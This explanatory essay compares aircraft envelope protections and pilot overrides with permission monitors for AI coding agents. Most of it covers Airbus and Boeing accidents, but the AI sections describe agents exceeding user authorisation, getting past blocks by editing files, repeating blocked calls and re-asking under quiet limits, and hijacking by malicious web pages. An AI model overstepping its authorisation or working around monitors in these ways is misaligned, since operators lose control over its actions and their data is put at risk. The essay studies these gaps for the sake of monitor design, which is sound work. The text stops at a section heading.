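The 17% miss rate comes from nine misses in 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because the cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

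### Why an independent test found 81% misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but not its limits. The tasks were cleaning up code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old build files, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Of the agent's 253 actions that changed something, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode let 115 of these through (81.0%). It blocked 22 of the 111 actions that stayed within the user's authorisation (19.8%).

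Part of the gap comes from actions that the classifier never checked. Auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without a check, because a developer can review them later. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file. In the test, 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project. The classifier checked the other 160 and missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked. The published rates imply that it missed 64 of 91, so the other 51 of the 115 misses were actions it never checked.

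Most of the remaining gap comes from how difficult the cases were. Anthropic measured false positives on ordinary tool calls, most of which nobody would question. Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the classifier had to determine exactly what the user had authorised. They attribute the difference to workload and don't describe the results as contradictory.

| Actions tested | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
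|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic staff | Not measured | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | Not measured |
| 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, before and after changes | 12%, then 7% | Not given |
| 253 actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | 19.8% |

Machine Heart reports that the classifier's miss rate fell from 94.4% to 77.6% as requests covered more objects, and that its false positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8% when the task moved from a low-risk setting to a high-risk one. The classifier most often missed small deletions of the wrong thing, and it seems to have responded more to how dangerous an action looked than to whether the user had allowed it.

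Auto mode's error rate depends on how it is used. An operator whose agents do routine coding should expect something closer to Anthropic's false positive rate, while the 81% is more relevant to one who gives vague instructions about shared servers. The test dates from April 2026, before Anthropic published its later changes, so the current version may do better on the same tasks.

### When most blocks are mistakes

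A low false positive rate does not mean that most blocks are correct. If p is the share of actions that are harmful, f the false positive rate and m the miss rate, then:

share of blocks that are mistaken = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + (1 − m)p]

The table applies Anthropic's figures, f = 0.4% and m = 17%, to 10,000 tool calls.

| Harmful actions | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Blocks that are mistaken |
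|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 83 | 40 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 | 40 | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 40 | 98% |

Most blocks are correct only if more than about one action in 210 is harmful. The true share is unknown and surely varies between operators, but for an agent doing routine work it could well be lower than that.

In the independent test, 22 of 49 blocks (45%) were mistaken. This share is smaller than in the middle row, even though the false positive rate was about 50 times higher, because more than half of the actions in the test were harmful. An operator therefore needs to know how often the agent misbehaves before judging a monitor by its share of mistaken blocks.

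The same arithmetic explains why there is a second stage. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the fast filter alone would block about 849 harmless actions and 9.3 harmful ones in every 10,000. Adding the slower check cuts the mistaken blocks to 40 but lets through roughly one more harmful action. Whether that is better overall depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

It also casts doubt on Anthropic's suggestion that the classifier is useful because about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a block. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 25 harmless calls has a 9.5% chance of at least one block (1 − 0.996²⁵ ≈ 0.095). Gusto's sessions may be longer or shorter, and many of its blocks may be justified, but false positives alone could produce a rate of about 10%.

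### The rule against long runs

A monitor can also misinterpret a correct measurement, as the A320's software did at Bilbao. The discarded rule against long runs in *Your Agent Has a Genome* applied to runs of 12 or more steps. It counted the steps accurately but mistakenly treated long runs as failing ones.

The assumption came from 92 early runs and turned out to be wrong once 347 runs had been collected, over eight days in March and April 2026. Runs longer than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for all runs. Failed runs were shorter on average than successful ones (7.1 steps compared with 8.8) because agents that failed tended to get stuck planning and exploring before they had done much. If the monitor had stopped every run at its sixteenth step, about 97% of those stops would have ended a run that was going to succeed.

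These figures come from a single agent system, and long runs may be the ones where the agent was already making progress. In 246 of the 347 runs, the monitor was active and could warn the agent about other problems, which may have helped some long runs finish. A different agent that loops for hundreds of steps might still need a limit on length.

The developer could discover the mistake because this monitor only adds advice to the agent's context, so long runs continued and their outcomes were recorded. A hard stop would have ended those runs and counted them all as unfinished, so nobody could have seen how many were about to succeed. Before enforcing such a rule, an operator can log the runs it would have stopped and check how they ended.

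## Who may override the limit

Every limit will sometimes block an action it should allow, so somebody may need the power to lift it. But the same power can be used to lift a limit that is working correctly. Aviation Today reported a 1999 disagreement over whether Airbus pilots should have an override button. Ron Rogers, who led the pilots' union's flight tests, wanted one, but John Lauber, the head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, did not.

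### The argument over a button

Rogers's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Designers cannot foresee every situation.
2. The pilot in command is responsible for the flight.
3. The pilot must therefore be able to override a limit in an emergency.

To support the first premise, Rogers cited the F-16. Its designers had not predicted a deep stall, and its hard limits left pilots too little control to recover from one. Until engineers added a manual override, pilots could only eject. He also cited an Airbus A300 whose cockpit displays all went blank for a time during an upset. Airbus had programmed a reset for any roll faster than 40 degrees per second because it assumed no A300 would roll that fast.

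Airbus limits the load factor to 2.5 g, but certification rules require the structure to withstand 50% more, or 3.75 g. One press of Rogers's button would raise the limit to 3 g, and a second would raise it to 3.5 g.

The extra load could matter in a dive. An aircraft that pulls out of a dive of angle θ at constant speed V and load factor n loses this much height:

(V²/g) × ln[(n − cos θ) / (n − 1)]

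A pilot pulling out of a 30° dive at 400 knots loses about 1,210 feet at 2.5 g and 740 feet at 3.5 g, ignoring the time the load takes to build up. A pilot who started to pull 1,000 feet above the ground would therefore crash at 2.5 g but clear the ground at 3.5 g.

Lauber conceded that Airbus's designers had probably missed some situations, but he disagreed with the conclusion. Another half g, he said, could take a pilot "from an incipient stall right into a stall". Pilots would also need training to use the button, and there were no data to base that training on. Few pilots come close to even 2.5 g in training, and Airbus aimed to keep aircraft out of situations that call for more.

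He compared the limits to anti-skid brakes, which stop an aircraft better than a pilot could, even though the pilot isn't in control while they work. Rogers replied that pilots can switch anti-skid off.

Lauber's point about stalls depends on which limits the button releases. At 3.5 g, an aircraft stalls at about 1.9 (√3.5) times its normal stall speed. A pilot who demands 3.5 g at a lower speed will stall unless the angle-of-attack limit is still working. A button that raised only the load limit would leave that protection in place. But Rogers's report also suggested a button to "drop" the protections, and Lauber's objection applies fully to that version.

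Several aircraft already had overrides, some much broader than others:

| Aircraft | What the pilot does | What it releases |
|---|---|---|
| MD-90 | Pushes the throttles through a brake bar | Extra thrust, with engine overspeed protection still on |
| Canadair Regional Jet | Flips a switch near the captain's knee | The stick pusher |
| Embraer EMB-145 | Presses a button on the control yoke | The stick pusher, autopilot and elevator trim |
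| Boeing 777 | Operates a guarded overhead switch | All the flight computers' protections |

The MD-90's override is the closest to Rogers's stepped button. It is also the easiest to defend, because airlines often limit thrust to save fuel and engine wear, and few would give up altitude in an emergency to spare an engine. In a United Airlines simulator, an A320 that met wind shear after take-off lost an average of 495 feet with one engine model and 395 feet with another that gave about 10% more thrust.

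For limits that protect safety, the dispute comes down to a comparison. Judged by results alone, an override is worth having if:

w × a × B > (1 − w) × b × H

Here w is the share of interventions that are wrong, a is the chance that the pilot overrides a wrong one, and b is the chance that the pilot overrides a right one. B is the average benefit of overriding a wrong intervention, and H is the average harm of overriding a right one. Rogers's first premise establishes only that w is above zero. Lauber worries that b may be high among pilots who have never practised.

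Rogers's second premise, unlike the first, is about who should decide, even if a computer would decide slightly better on average. It is weaker when other people bear the consequences, as an airliner's passengers do.

### China Airlines 006 and Warsaw

Rogers's main example of a crew that went beyond 2.5 g was China Airlines Flight 006. On 19 February 1985, this Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes how the autopilot kept the wings level until it reached the limit of its control authority. The captain had not used the rudder to correct the uneven thrust. The aircraft rolled onto its back and dived, and the load peaked at 4.8 g and later at 5.1 g. Parts of the tail broke off, but the captain regained control at about 9,500 feet and landed at San Francisco.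 Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

The flight shows that an airliner can survive twice its design load, but not that the recovery required that much. The load peaked at about 30,500 feet and again at about 19,000 feet, so the aircraft had plenty of height left both times. It fell another 21,000 feet after the first peak. The NTSB concluded that the crew had probably become disoriented in cloud. The captain began to recover the aircraft when he came out of the cloud and could see the horizon, which probably helped him more than the extra load did. Rogers's button would also have allowed no more than 3.5 g.

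Lauber argued that an Airbus A340 would not have got into the dive, because its low-speed protection would have let the plane descend to maintain speed. This is plausible, since the 747 lost speed for nearly two minutes while the autopilot held its altitude. However, Lauber was describing how the design should behave, and nobody had tested it in that situation.

The crash of a Lufthansa A320 at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 supports Rogers better. After touchdown, an A320 slows down with its wheel brakes, reverse thrust and ground spoilers, which are panels that reduce the wings' lift. To keep pilots from using reverse thrust or ground spoilers in the air, the computer locks them until it detects a landing. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions:

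- reverse thrust needs weight on both main landing gears;
- the spoilers need weight on both, or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both.

The crew had banked slightly to counter a crosswind, so the right gear touched the wet runway first. Four seconds later the pilot selected full reverse, which had no effect. The left gear touched down five seconds after that, with 1,275 of the runway's 2,800 metres left. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. One pilot and one passenger died.

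The commission estimated that the aircraft needed about 310 metres more to stop, at its average deceleration of about 2.1 metres per second squared. By a rough calculation, starting that deceleration when the pilot selected reverse would have saved about 210 metres, so the aircraft would have reached the embankment needing only about 100 metres more to stop. An override would therefore probably have made the accident much less severe, if the pilot had used it at once.

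The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and the design as a contributing factor. The crew had landed too fast and with too much tailwind, and could still have abandoned the landing. The commission also found that the crew could not override the lock, and it recommended that Airbus study an emergency override.

According to Rogers, Airbus changed the trigger instead. The speed brakes now extend slightly when only one wheel carries weight, which presses the aircraft onto the runway until the other systems unlock. This deals with the Warsaw case and still prevents a pilot from using reverse thrust in the air. It may not help in the next unforeseen situation, which is what worried Rogers.

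### Three crews and a working stick pusher

Lauber's worry, that pilots will override a limit that is right, also has accidents behind it. On 18 June 1972, a Trident airliner crashed near Staines shortly after taking off from Heathrow, killing all 118 people on board. AAIB's *Report of the Public Inquiry* (1973) gives the sequence, in seconds from the start of the take-off run:

- **114:** A crew member retracts the droops, movable leading edges that let the wing fly slowly. The speed is 162 knots, and the minimum for retracting them is 225.
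- **116:** The stick pusher lowers the nose to prevent a stall.
- **124 and 127:** The pusher acts again.
- **128:** A crew member pulls the lever that disables the pusher.
- **150:** The aircraft hits the ground.

The pusher activated correctly all three times. The inquiry found that the aircraft should have recovered if the crew had extended the droops again before pulling the lever, or had held the column forward after a push. Whoever pulled the lever did so deliberately, because the crew had not realised that the retracted droops were causing the problem.

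The Trident's stick shaker, which warns of a stall, needed only one sensor to set it off and sometimes gave false alarms. The stick pusher needed two sensors to agree, and it had not fired falsely in flight for about six and a half years. But until 1966, pilots who suspected a false alarm from the shaker had instructions to disable the pusher as well. The inquiry doubted that pilots knew enough about the difference between the two systems, so the shaker's false alarms may have damaged trust in the pusher. People could similarly lose trust in an AI monitor's well-founded blocks if they look just like its tentative warnings.

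On 14 October 2004, two Pinnacle Airlines pilots were flying a Bombardier CRJ-200 without passengers to its next airport. They climbed to 41,000 feet and stalled. Both engines stopped, the pilots could not restart them, and both died in the crash. Excel (2009), a pilots' forum user, summarises the flight data in *Pinnacle #3701 and Colgan #3407* as showing that the pilots repeatedly pulled against the stick pusher. The NTSB's *Crash of Pinnacle Airlines Flight 3701* (2007) lists unprofessional behaviour, poor airmanship and inadequate training among the causes.

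On 12 February 2009, the crew of Colgan Air Flight 3407 let their Bombardier Q400 slow on the approach to Buffalo until the stick shaker warned of a stall. The captain pulled back on the control column, which stalled the wing. When the stick pusher activated to lower the nose, he overpowered it and made the stall worse. Everyone on board died. The NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) found that his inputs did not match his training and were consistent with startle and confusion.

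Boeing's soft limits take physical effort to override, which is meant to ensure that the pilot does so deliberately. But force is poor evidence of a considered decision, because a startled pilot may pull very hard in the wrong direction. The Colgan captain pulled against the stick pusher without recognising that it was helping him. Even a deliberate override can be a mistake, as it was at Staines.

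These accidents prove that b, the chance of overriding a correct intervention, is above zero, but not how large it is. A crew that rightly overrides a false push lands safely and rarely appears in an accident report. Three of the eight pushes that Tridents had in flight between 1965 and 1973 were false. Rogers also mentions lightning that welded both of an aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors in place and led to false stall warnings. On the 737 MAX, the crews who died were trying to overcome a wrong intervention.

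In its findings on Colgan, the NTSB calls for more pilot training in what the pusher does. This recommendation supports Lauber's view that an override is dangerous without training, and it leaves pilots with the override, as Rogers wanted.

### When an AI agent insists

A system that limits an AI agent can let the agent or the human operator override the limit. AgentLTL's block-and-warn setting lets the agent do so, because a blocked call runs if the agent immediately repeats it. A soft limit of this kind is only as good as the agent's judgement.

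The agent's own judgement often leads to the block. An agent that has misread "free some space" as permission to delete a client's files will probably still interpret it that way when the monitor blocks the deletion. The Colgan captain made a similar error twice, first when he pulled back on the controls and stalled the aircraft, and again when he resisted the recovery. An override is more useful when the agent has information that the monitor lacks.

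The effect of letting an agent insist on blocked actions depends on whether it can tell mistaken blocks from correct ones. Suppose a monitor has blocked 40 harmless actions and eight harmful ones, and the agent insists on 90% of the harmless ones, so 36 get through. If it insists on only 10% of the harmful ones, about one gets through. If it insists on 90% of the harmful ones too, about seven get through, and the monitor stops only about one.

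The problem is worse if a malicious web page has taken control of the agent, because the page's author can then use the agent's override by telling the agent to repeat any call that the monitor blocks.

It makes sense to let an agent override a rule, such as a reminder to read a file before editing a copy of it, when a mistake would do little harm and could be undone. This reasoning does not extend to permanent deletion. If the agent has found a backup of "renders_old", it can report where the backup is, and the monitor or the operator can check it and decide whether to approve the deletion.

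An operator could extend more trust to an agent as evidence accumulates. To collect that evidence, the monitor could keep blocking calls but record which ones the agent would have insisted on. The operator could then review a sample to estimate a and b directly for that agent on that kind of work.

### Whether operators use their authority

The operator has a stronger claim to an override than the agent does, because the operator is responsible for the result and knows better than the agent or the monitor what the instructions meant. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, quotes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto: "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

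Operators often have this authority but don't use it carefully. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, the 1,053 paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the monitor blocked 89%.

Testers refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the monitor allowed. Adding their refusals to the monitor's blocks would have raised the share of them caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

An approval is also weak evidence that a command is safe. Testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, not much less than the 97% of all prompts that users approve. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, these rates imply that about one in 1,120 approved commands is dangerous. This estimate is rough because it combines rates from testers and ordinary users.

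Anthropic ran the study on its own product, and an outside vendor recorded the answers. The testers worked in a test environment where none of their own files were at risk, and approving the prompt did no damage because only its text was dangerous. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which could have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

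Some of the difference in this comparison may come from the tasks rather than the quality of the review. In Vorwerck's interviews, Kunsman says he leaves auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If other users do the same, manual sessions will include more of the work where mistakes are serious.

Many users have also switched off much of the checking. Anthropic found that 62% had bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. Nearly half had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and almost all of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. Like the Trident's lever, such a rule stops the annoyance but also removes the protection. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules while it runs.

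People seem to use their authority better when they are asked fewer, larger questions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, which is some evidence of this, although they may reject a plan for being inelegant rather than dangerous. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, built a filter that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person, leaving a tenth as many questions to answer.

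Some operators use their authority to tighten the limits. Zhou reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they may be more careful than most.

These results raise a doubt about auto mode's return to manual approval after three blocks in a row, which gives the decision to a person just when the agent's actions look most suspicious. The design is sensible if the blocks make the person more alert, but Anthropic's study did not test that. If people keep approving at their usual rate, the agent may have more freedom after three blocks than it had before.

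### Stopping an agent and lifting its limits

Formal rules on human control of AI mostly cover the power to stop a system. Rogers instead wanted the power to make a system exceed its limits, and an operator may need both.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or to run critical infrastructure. Their providers must design them so that a person can disregard, override or reverse their output. The person must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. To reach a safe state, an agent converting a database might first have to finish or undo its current step.

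The Act's original text applied these duties to such systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Most coding agents that tidy up a disk would not count as high-risk.

Article 14 has no provision specifically for monitors, but a monitor's block could count as an output that the person in charge may override. The article also requires that the people in charge can stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on automation. A stop button alone would not meet that requirement if the person who could press it approved almost everything.

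Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. An agent under this code could not decide for itself to override a limit, though it could presumably use a block-and-warn rule if the operator had chosen one. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

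## Mode confusion after an unnoticed intervention

A pilot who doesn't know that a limit is acting can't make use of an override. A mode is the rule that a computer is currently using to turn inputs into actions, such as the A330's normal or alternate law. A pilot or an AI agent is in mode confusion if it expects a different rule from the one in force and the difference affects what it should do next. An agent that doesn't know about a spending cap of 1,000 units isn't in mode confusion when it buys something for 5 units, because the cap doesn't affect that purchase.

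People may not know that a protection has engaged, that it is no longer available, or how to disengage it. There is a well-documented Airbus case of each, although the cases overlap.

### The A340 that climbed by itself

On 2 October 2000, an A340 bound for New York was cruising over the North Atlantic at about 36,000 feet. An A330 was slowly overtaking it on the same track, 1,000 feet higher. Together they carried 574 people. *Airbus A330 C-GGWD, Airbus A340 TC-JDN* (2001), a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes what happened when both aircraft flew into turbulence.

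The turbulence took the A340 past its speed limit, which set off the master warning and disengaged the autopilot. Five seconds later one of the pilots probably closed the thrust levers, but neither touched the sidestick. Ten seconds after the warning, the computer's corrected value for the angle of attack reached alpha prot, and the stall protection engaged. At cruising speed, a wing held at that angle produces more lift than the aircraft weighs, so the A340 climbed, at up to 6,000 feet per minute.

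The cockpit had no message or sound to signal this change of control law. The crew first moved the stick 18 seconds after the protection engaged. By then the A340 was climbing through about flight level 372 and had already passed through the A330's level, a few hundred feet to one side of it. It peaked at flight level 384. The A330's captain heard a collision warning to climb, but the A340 had passed him before he could react.

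A light push on the stick, held for just over a second, would have released the protection but might not have prevented the conflict. The overspeed chime had delayed the autopilot alarm by about six seconds, and the AAIB thought the A340 could well have climbed 300 feet even if the crew had pushed as soon as they heard that alarm. That is enough to set off a collision warning in an aircraft 1,000 feet above. The AAIB warned against assuming that a different crew would have contained the climb.

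The commander later remembered seeing an "Alpha Lock" warning. This was probably the indication for alpha floor, the function that applies full thrust when the aircraft gets slow. If so, he noticed a consequence of the climb but not the protection causing it.

The A330 flew through the same turbulence with its autopilot on and stayed within 150 feet of its level. Angle-of-attack protection works only in manual flight, and it engaged on the A340 when the aircraft was in that mode but nobody was flying it.

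Something similar happened to an Air France A340 over the Atlantic in 2011. According to BEA's *Serious incident on 22 July 2011* (2012), the overspeed warning sounded in turbulence, and the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the stick back for six seconds. He did not remember pulling it. The disconnection sound, which lasts at most 1.5 seconds, never played because the overspeed chime masked it. The aircraft climbed more than 3,000 feet. The captain did not realise the autopilot was off until 99 seconds after the co-pilot had disconnected it.

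In 2011 the protection worked as intended. BEA concluded that without it, the aircraft would have kept climbing until the stall warning sounded. The crew were mainly confused about the autopilot, and the remedy was a disconnection alarm that lasts longer than the noise around it. On newer types such as the Boeing 787 and the Airbus A380, this alarm continues until a pilot cancels it.

### Air France 447: a protection that had gone

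On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to alternate law, a control mode that does not limit the angle of attack. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed. The stall warning began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the disconnection. The pilots never recovered from the stall, and all 228 people on board died.

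The display did show the change of law, and the other pilot read "alternate law" aloud. But investigators thought the pilot flying may not have understood what it implied, and may have still believed, as many pilots did, that the aircraft could not stall. Nobody can be sure, because he never mentioned the stall warning. He may also have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, since he reduced thrust at one point and said he had an impression of speed.

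The display listed the protections as lost, although the load factor limit still worked, and did not show that rejected speed readings were the cause. The stick did not help the pilots recognize the change either, because in alternate law it still commanded load factor and the aircraft handled much as before in pitch.

Then the stall warning became misleading. Whenever the measured speed was very low, the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid and silenced the warning. It therefore stopped deep in the stall, with the wing at around 40° to the oncoming air. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling back, which stopped it. The pilots could not tell from the silence whether the wing was flying normally or the computers had no usable data.

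Monitors for AI agents have the same ambiguity. If an operator sees no blocks all night, the agent may have behaved well, or the monitor may have crashed. The gates that Reddy and colleagues tested on an airline's bookings let a call through if the gates' code failed. That keeps the agent working, but an operator who doesn't hear of the failure will keep relying on a limit that is no longer enforced. A regular signal that the monitor is running would let the operator tell good behavior from a crashed monitor.

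### Perpignan: how trim became a trap

During a check flight at Perpignan in 2008, frozen sensors kept an A320's angle-of-attack protection from engaging, so the aircraft stalled. The trim contributed more than the lost protection to the crew's failure to recover.

Automatic trim moves the large, slow stabiliser so that the small, quick elevator can return to neutral. If the aircraft slows while the pilot holds the nose up, the trim winds the stabiliser further and further in the nose-up direction. A pilot who then pushes the stick forward is using the small surface against the large one. The nose comes down only if:

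nose-down effect of the elevator > nose-up effects of the stabiliser and the engines

The engines hang below the wings, so adding thrust also pushes the nose up.

Stall protection normally stops the trim from winding past alpha prot. On this flight the protection never engaged, so the trim kept moving until it reached its stop. The rest of the sequence comes from Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the official report. The stall warning sounded at 99 knots. The captain applied full thrust and pushed the stick forward, and the aircraft began to roll and pitch violently. These movements made the airspeed readings disagree, and the computers reverted to direct law, in which automatic trim no longer works. The display showed "USE MAN PITCH TRIM", but nobody turned the trim wheel or reduced the thrust.

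Niedermeier and Lambregts report that the elevator took five seconds to reach its full nose-down position and then stayed there for 25 seconds while the nose rose from 8° to 58°. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first stall warning. All seven people on board died.

This is the clearest case of a crew not finding the way out, because the captain was pushing the correct control as far as it would go but needed a different one. It is also partly a case of not knowing that a function had stopped, since Niedermeier and Lambregts infer that the pilots had not realised the automatic trim was off. They quote the official report's explanation, "the habit of having the automatic trim system available". The trim wheels beside the pilots had turned as the stabiliser moved, and the instruction was on the display, but a pilot in a violent upset may not read this information.

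On Air France 447, automatic trim did harm because it kept operating. It moved the stabiliser from 3° to 13° nose-up in about a minute, and the stabiliser stayed there until the aircraft hit the sea.

The control law can add to the problem. Part of the elevator command is a running total of the difference between the response the pilot has asked for and the response the aircraft has given:

elevator command = direct response to the stick + accumulated error

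A stalled wing cannot produce the response, so the error accumulates and moves the elevator further nose-up. Suppose the accumulated total commands 20° nose-up, and pushing the stick fully forward directly commands 15° nose-down. The elevator then stays 5° nose-up until the total falls. Existing designs keep the total from growing once the elevator reaches the end of its travel, which limits the effect but doesn't remove it. Boeing's control law also keeps such a total, so the problem is not unique to hard limits.

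After the Perpignan crash, the French investigators recommended studying how to warn crews when the control law changes, or how to train them to recognise the change. The A380 shows the stabiliser's position directly below the main flight display, where pilots are more likely to see it.

### Letting pilots feel the limit

In *Flight Envelope Information-Augmented Display for Enhanced Pilot Situation Awareness*, Ackerman, Seefeldt and colleagues point out that when envelope protection intervenes, the pilot has to infer this from the aircraft's behaviour or an alert. They designed a display that marks the limits on the ordinary instruments and also shows them in terms of the pilot's control movements. They had planned simulator tests but not yet run them.

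Researchers at Delft University of Technology tried using touch instead. A standard Airbus sidestick cannot push back, so they used sticks that could and tested three designs in simulators, using an aircraft model that flew like an A320. *Flying by Feeling* (Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues, 2021) brings the results together. Most of the runs involved windshear, a sudden change in the wind that forced the pilots to fly close to the limits.

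| Design | Pilots | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed: a tick at the edge of the safe range, shaking, a stiffer stick and a shifted centre | 11 Airbus pilots | Windshear in normal and alternate law, icing in alternate law, each with and without the feedback | No significant change in performance, safety margins or workload |
| Vibration: ticks that indicate which way to move the stick | 24 private pilots | Eight windshear runs each, four with the feedback and four without | No significant difference |
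| Force: a stiffer stick that also moves towards the correct position | 12 private pilots, compared with 12 who had no feedback and 12 who had vibration | Four windshear runs with the feedback, then four without | Safer on the first run than with vibration; worse once the force was removed |

Van Baelen, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of a Haptic Feedback System for Flight Envelope Protection*, report that professional pilots clearly preferred having the mixed design, even though it made no measurable difference. With only 11 pilots, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. But the pilots' preference is not evidence that they will notice a protection in time.

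Vibration did not reduce the height lost by pilots meeting the windshear for the first time. They lost an average of 400 metres on the first run, compared with 394 metres for those with no feedback. Vibration may, however, have helped them learn. *Evaluating Stick Stiffness and Position Guidance for Feedback on Flight Envelope Protection*, which covers the three-group comparison, reports faster learning with vibration than without it. The 24-pilot test showed the same trend, but statistical analysis did not confirm it.

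Pilots with force feedback lost 316 metres on the first run. They exceeded the angle-of-attack limit by less, or for less time, than pilots with vibration, and the difference was statistically significant. The difference from pilots with no feedback was not significant (p = 0.1, against a threshold of 0.05). Van Baelen and colleagues conclude that force feedback improves safety from the first use. Their data point that way, but the evidence is weaker for the comparison with no feedback, which matters most for that claim.

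The group that had no feedback eventually flew as safely as the others. When the researchers removed the force feedback, those who had been using it flew worse, and some said they were missing information. A pilot who relies on a stick that pushes back may be worse off when a fault stops it from pushing, and the protection is likely to disappear at the same time.

None of these experiments reproduced the surprise of the North Atlantic event, because the researchers had explained the feedback to the pilots in detail and the pilots knew that emergencies might come. In the questionnaires on the vibration and force designs, the pilots' ratings of their own awareness did not change significantly either. The case for letting pilots feel a limit through the stick is plausible, but so far the accidents support it more than the experiments do.

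First encounters with a monitor's signals matter even more for AI agents than for pilots, who can practise with a new signal in a simulator. An agent that starts each session with no memory of the last one meets the monitor for the first time in every session, unless its developer has trained it on the monitor's messages or it keeps notes. The messages therefore need to make sense on first reading, so terse codes that take many runs to learn are a poor choice.

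### Vetoes, quiet reductions and extra states

Hard limits caused confusion over the North Atlantic mainly because they were silent. A refusal with a clear notice is about the easiest intervention to understand. The agent asked to delete the folder "renders_old", and the call returned a refusal. The agent may not understand why, but it will not think that it has deleted the folder.

Reducing an action without notice is worse. Suppose an agent asks for 40 units of computing time and receives 25. It could attribute the shortfall to a fault in the service, a shortage of machines, an error in its request, or intervention by a monitor. If it assumes a fault, the natural response is to ask again. A filter that allows a quarter of the remaining budget each time will then grant more, so the agent can get around the limit without intending to.

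Similarly, an operator who receives half of a report cannot tell from the report whether the agent judged half to be enough, ran into a broken tool, or lost access to its sources halfway through because a monitor intervened. Each problem needs a different fix. An operator who wrongly blames the agent may replace a good agent and leave a badly configured monitor in place.

Graded intervention also increases the number of states that somebody has to track. A monitor with three limits, each either open or blocking, has 2³ = 8 possible states. If each limit can also issue a warning, there are 3³ = 27. Most of these combinations will rarely occur, and an agent only needs to know about the limits that affect its next step. But a partial loss is harder to describe than a total one, as the inaccurate message on Air France 447 illustrates. Niedermeier and Lambregts similarly note that each backup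 law tends to have its own characteristics, and so demands more of the crew.

A graded limit need not be more confusing than a hard one. The 777's heavy column lets the pilot feel the limit through the same control that is causing the problem, which works better than a separate light among twenty others. For an agent, the equivalent is to report the intervention in the result of the tool call. A monitor that moves "renders_old" to the recycle bin and returns "moved, not deleted" is less confusing than one that blocks the deletion and returns "error 403".

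On balance, an unannounced reduction is the most confusing response a monitor can make, and an announced veto is the least confusing. An announced reduction falls between them, closer to the veto if there are few grades of reduction. A builder who can't make notices reliable should prefer a small number of vetoes.

### What to send back to the agent

The three kinds of confusion suggest what a monitor's message should contain. For the agent that wants to free some disk space, it might look like this:

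| The agent may not know | The message should give | Example |
|---|---|---|
| That the monitor intervened | What the agent asked for, what actually ran, and why | Moved "renders_old" to the recycle bin instead of deleting it, because it has no backup. No disk space freed. |
| That a limit has changed or gone | The current limit, and when it changed | Deletions now need approval, after three blocks in a row. |
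| How to get out | What would release the limit, and who can do it | Make a backup and ask again, or ask the operator. |

The words "no disk space freed" are easy to leave out. Without them, an agent that finds the disk still full may conclude that another program is filling it and start deleting other folders. The agent needs to know how the intervention affects its task, which the name of the substitute action doesn't always make clear.

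The message also has to keep its effect, because agents follow written guidance less as a run goes on. When the agent next tries to delete something, the monitor can remind it that deletions now need approval, much as newer aircraft keep sounding the autopilot alarm.

If a malicious web page has taken control of an agent, a full explanation of each block will help the page's author find a request that gets through. The monitor could then leave out which rule it applied and what would satisfy it, but still report that it intervened. Falsely reporting that the call succeeded might slow down an attacker, but it would also mislead an honest agent, and the attacker can often check whether the attack worked.

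### What the operator hears

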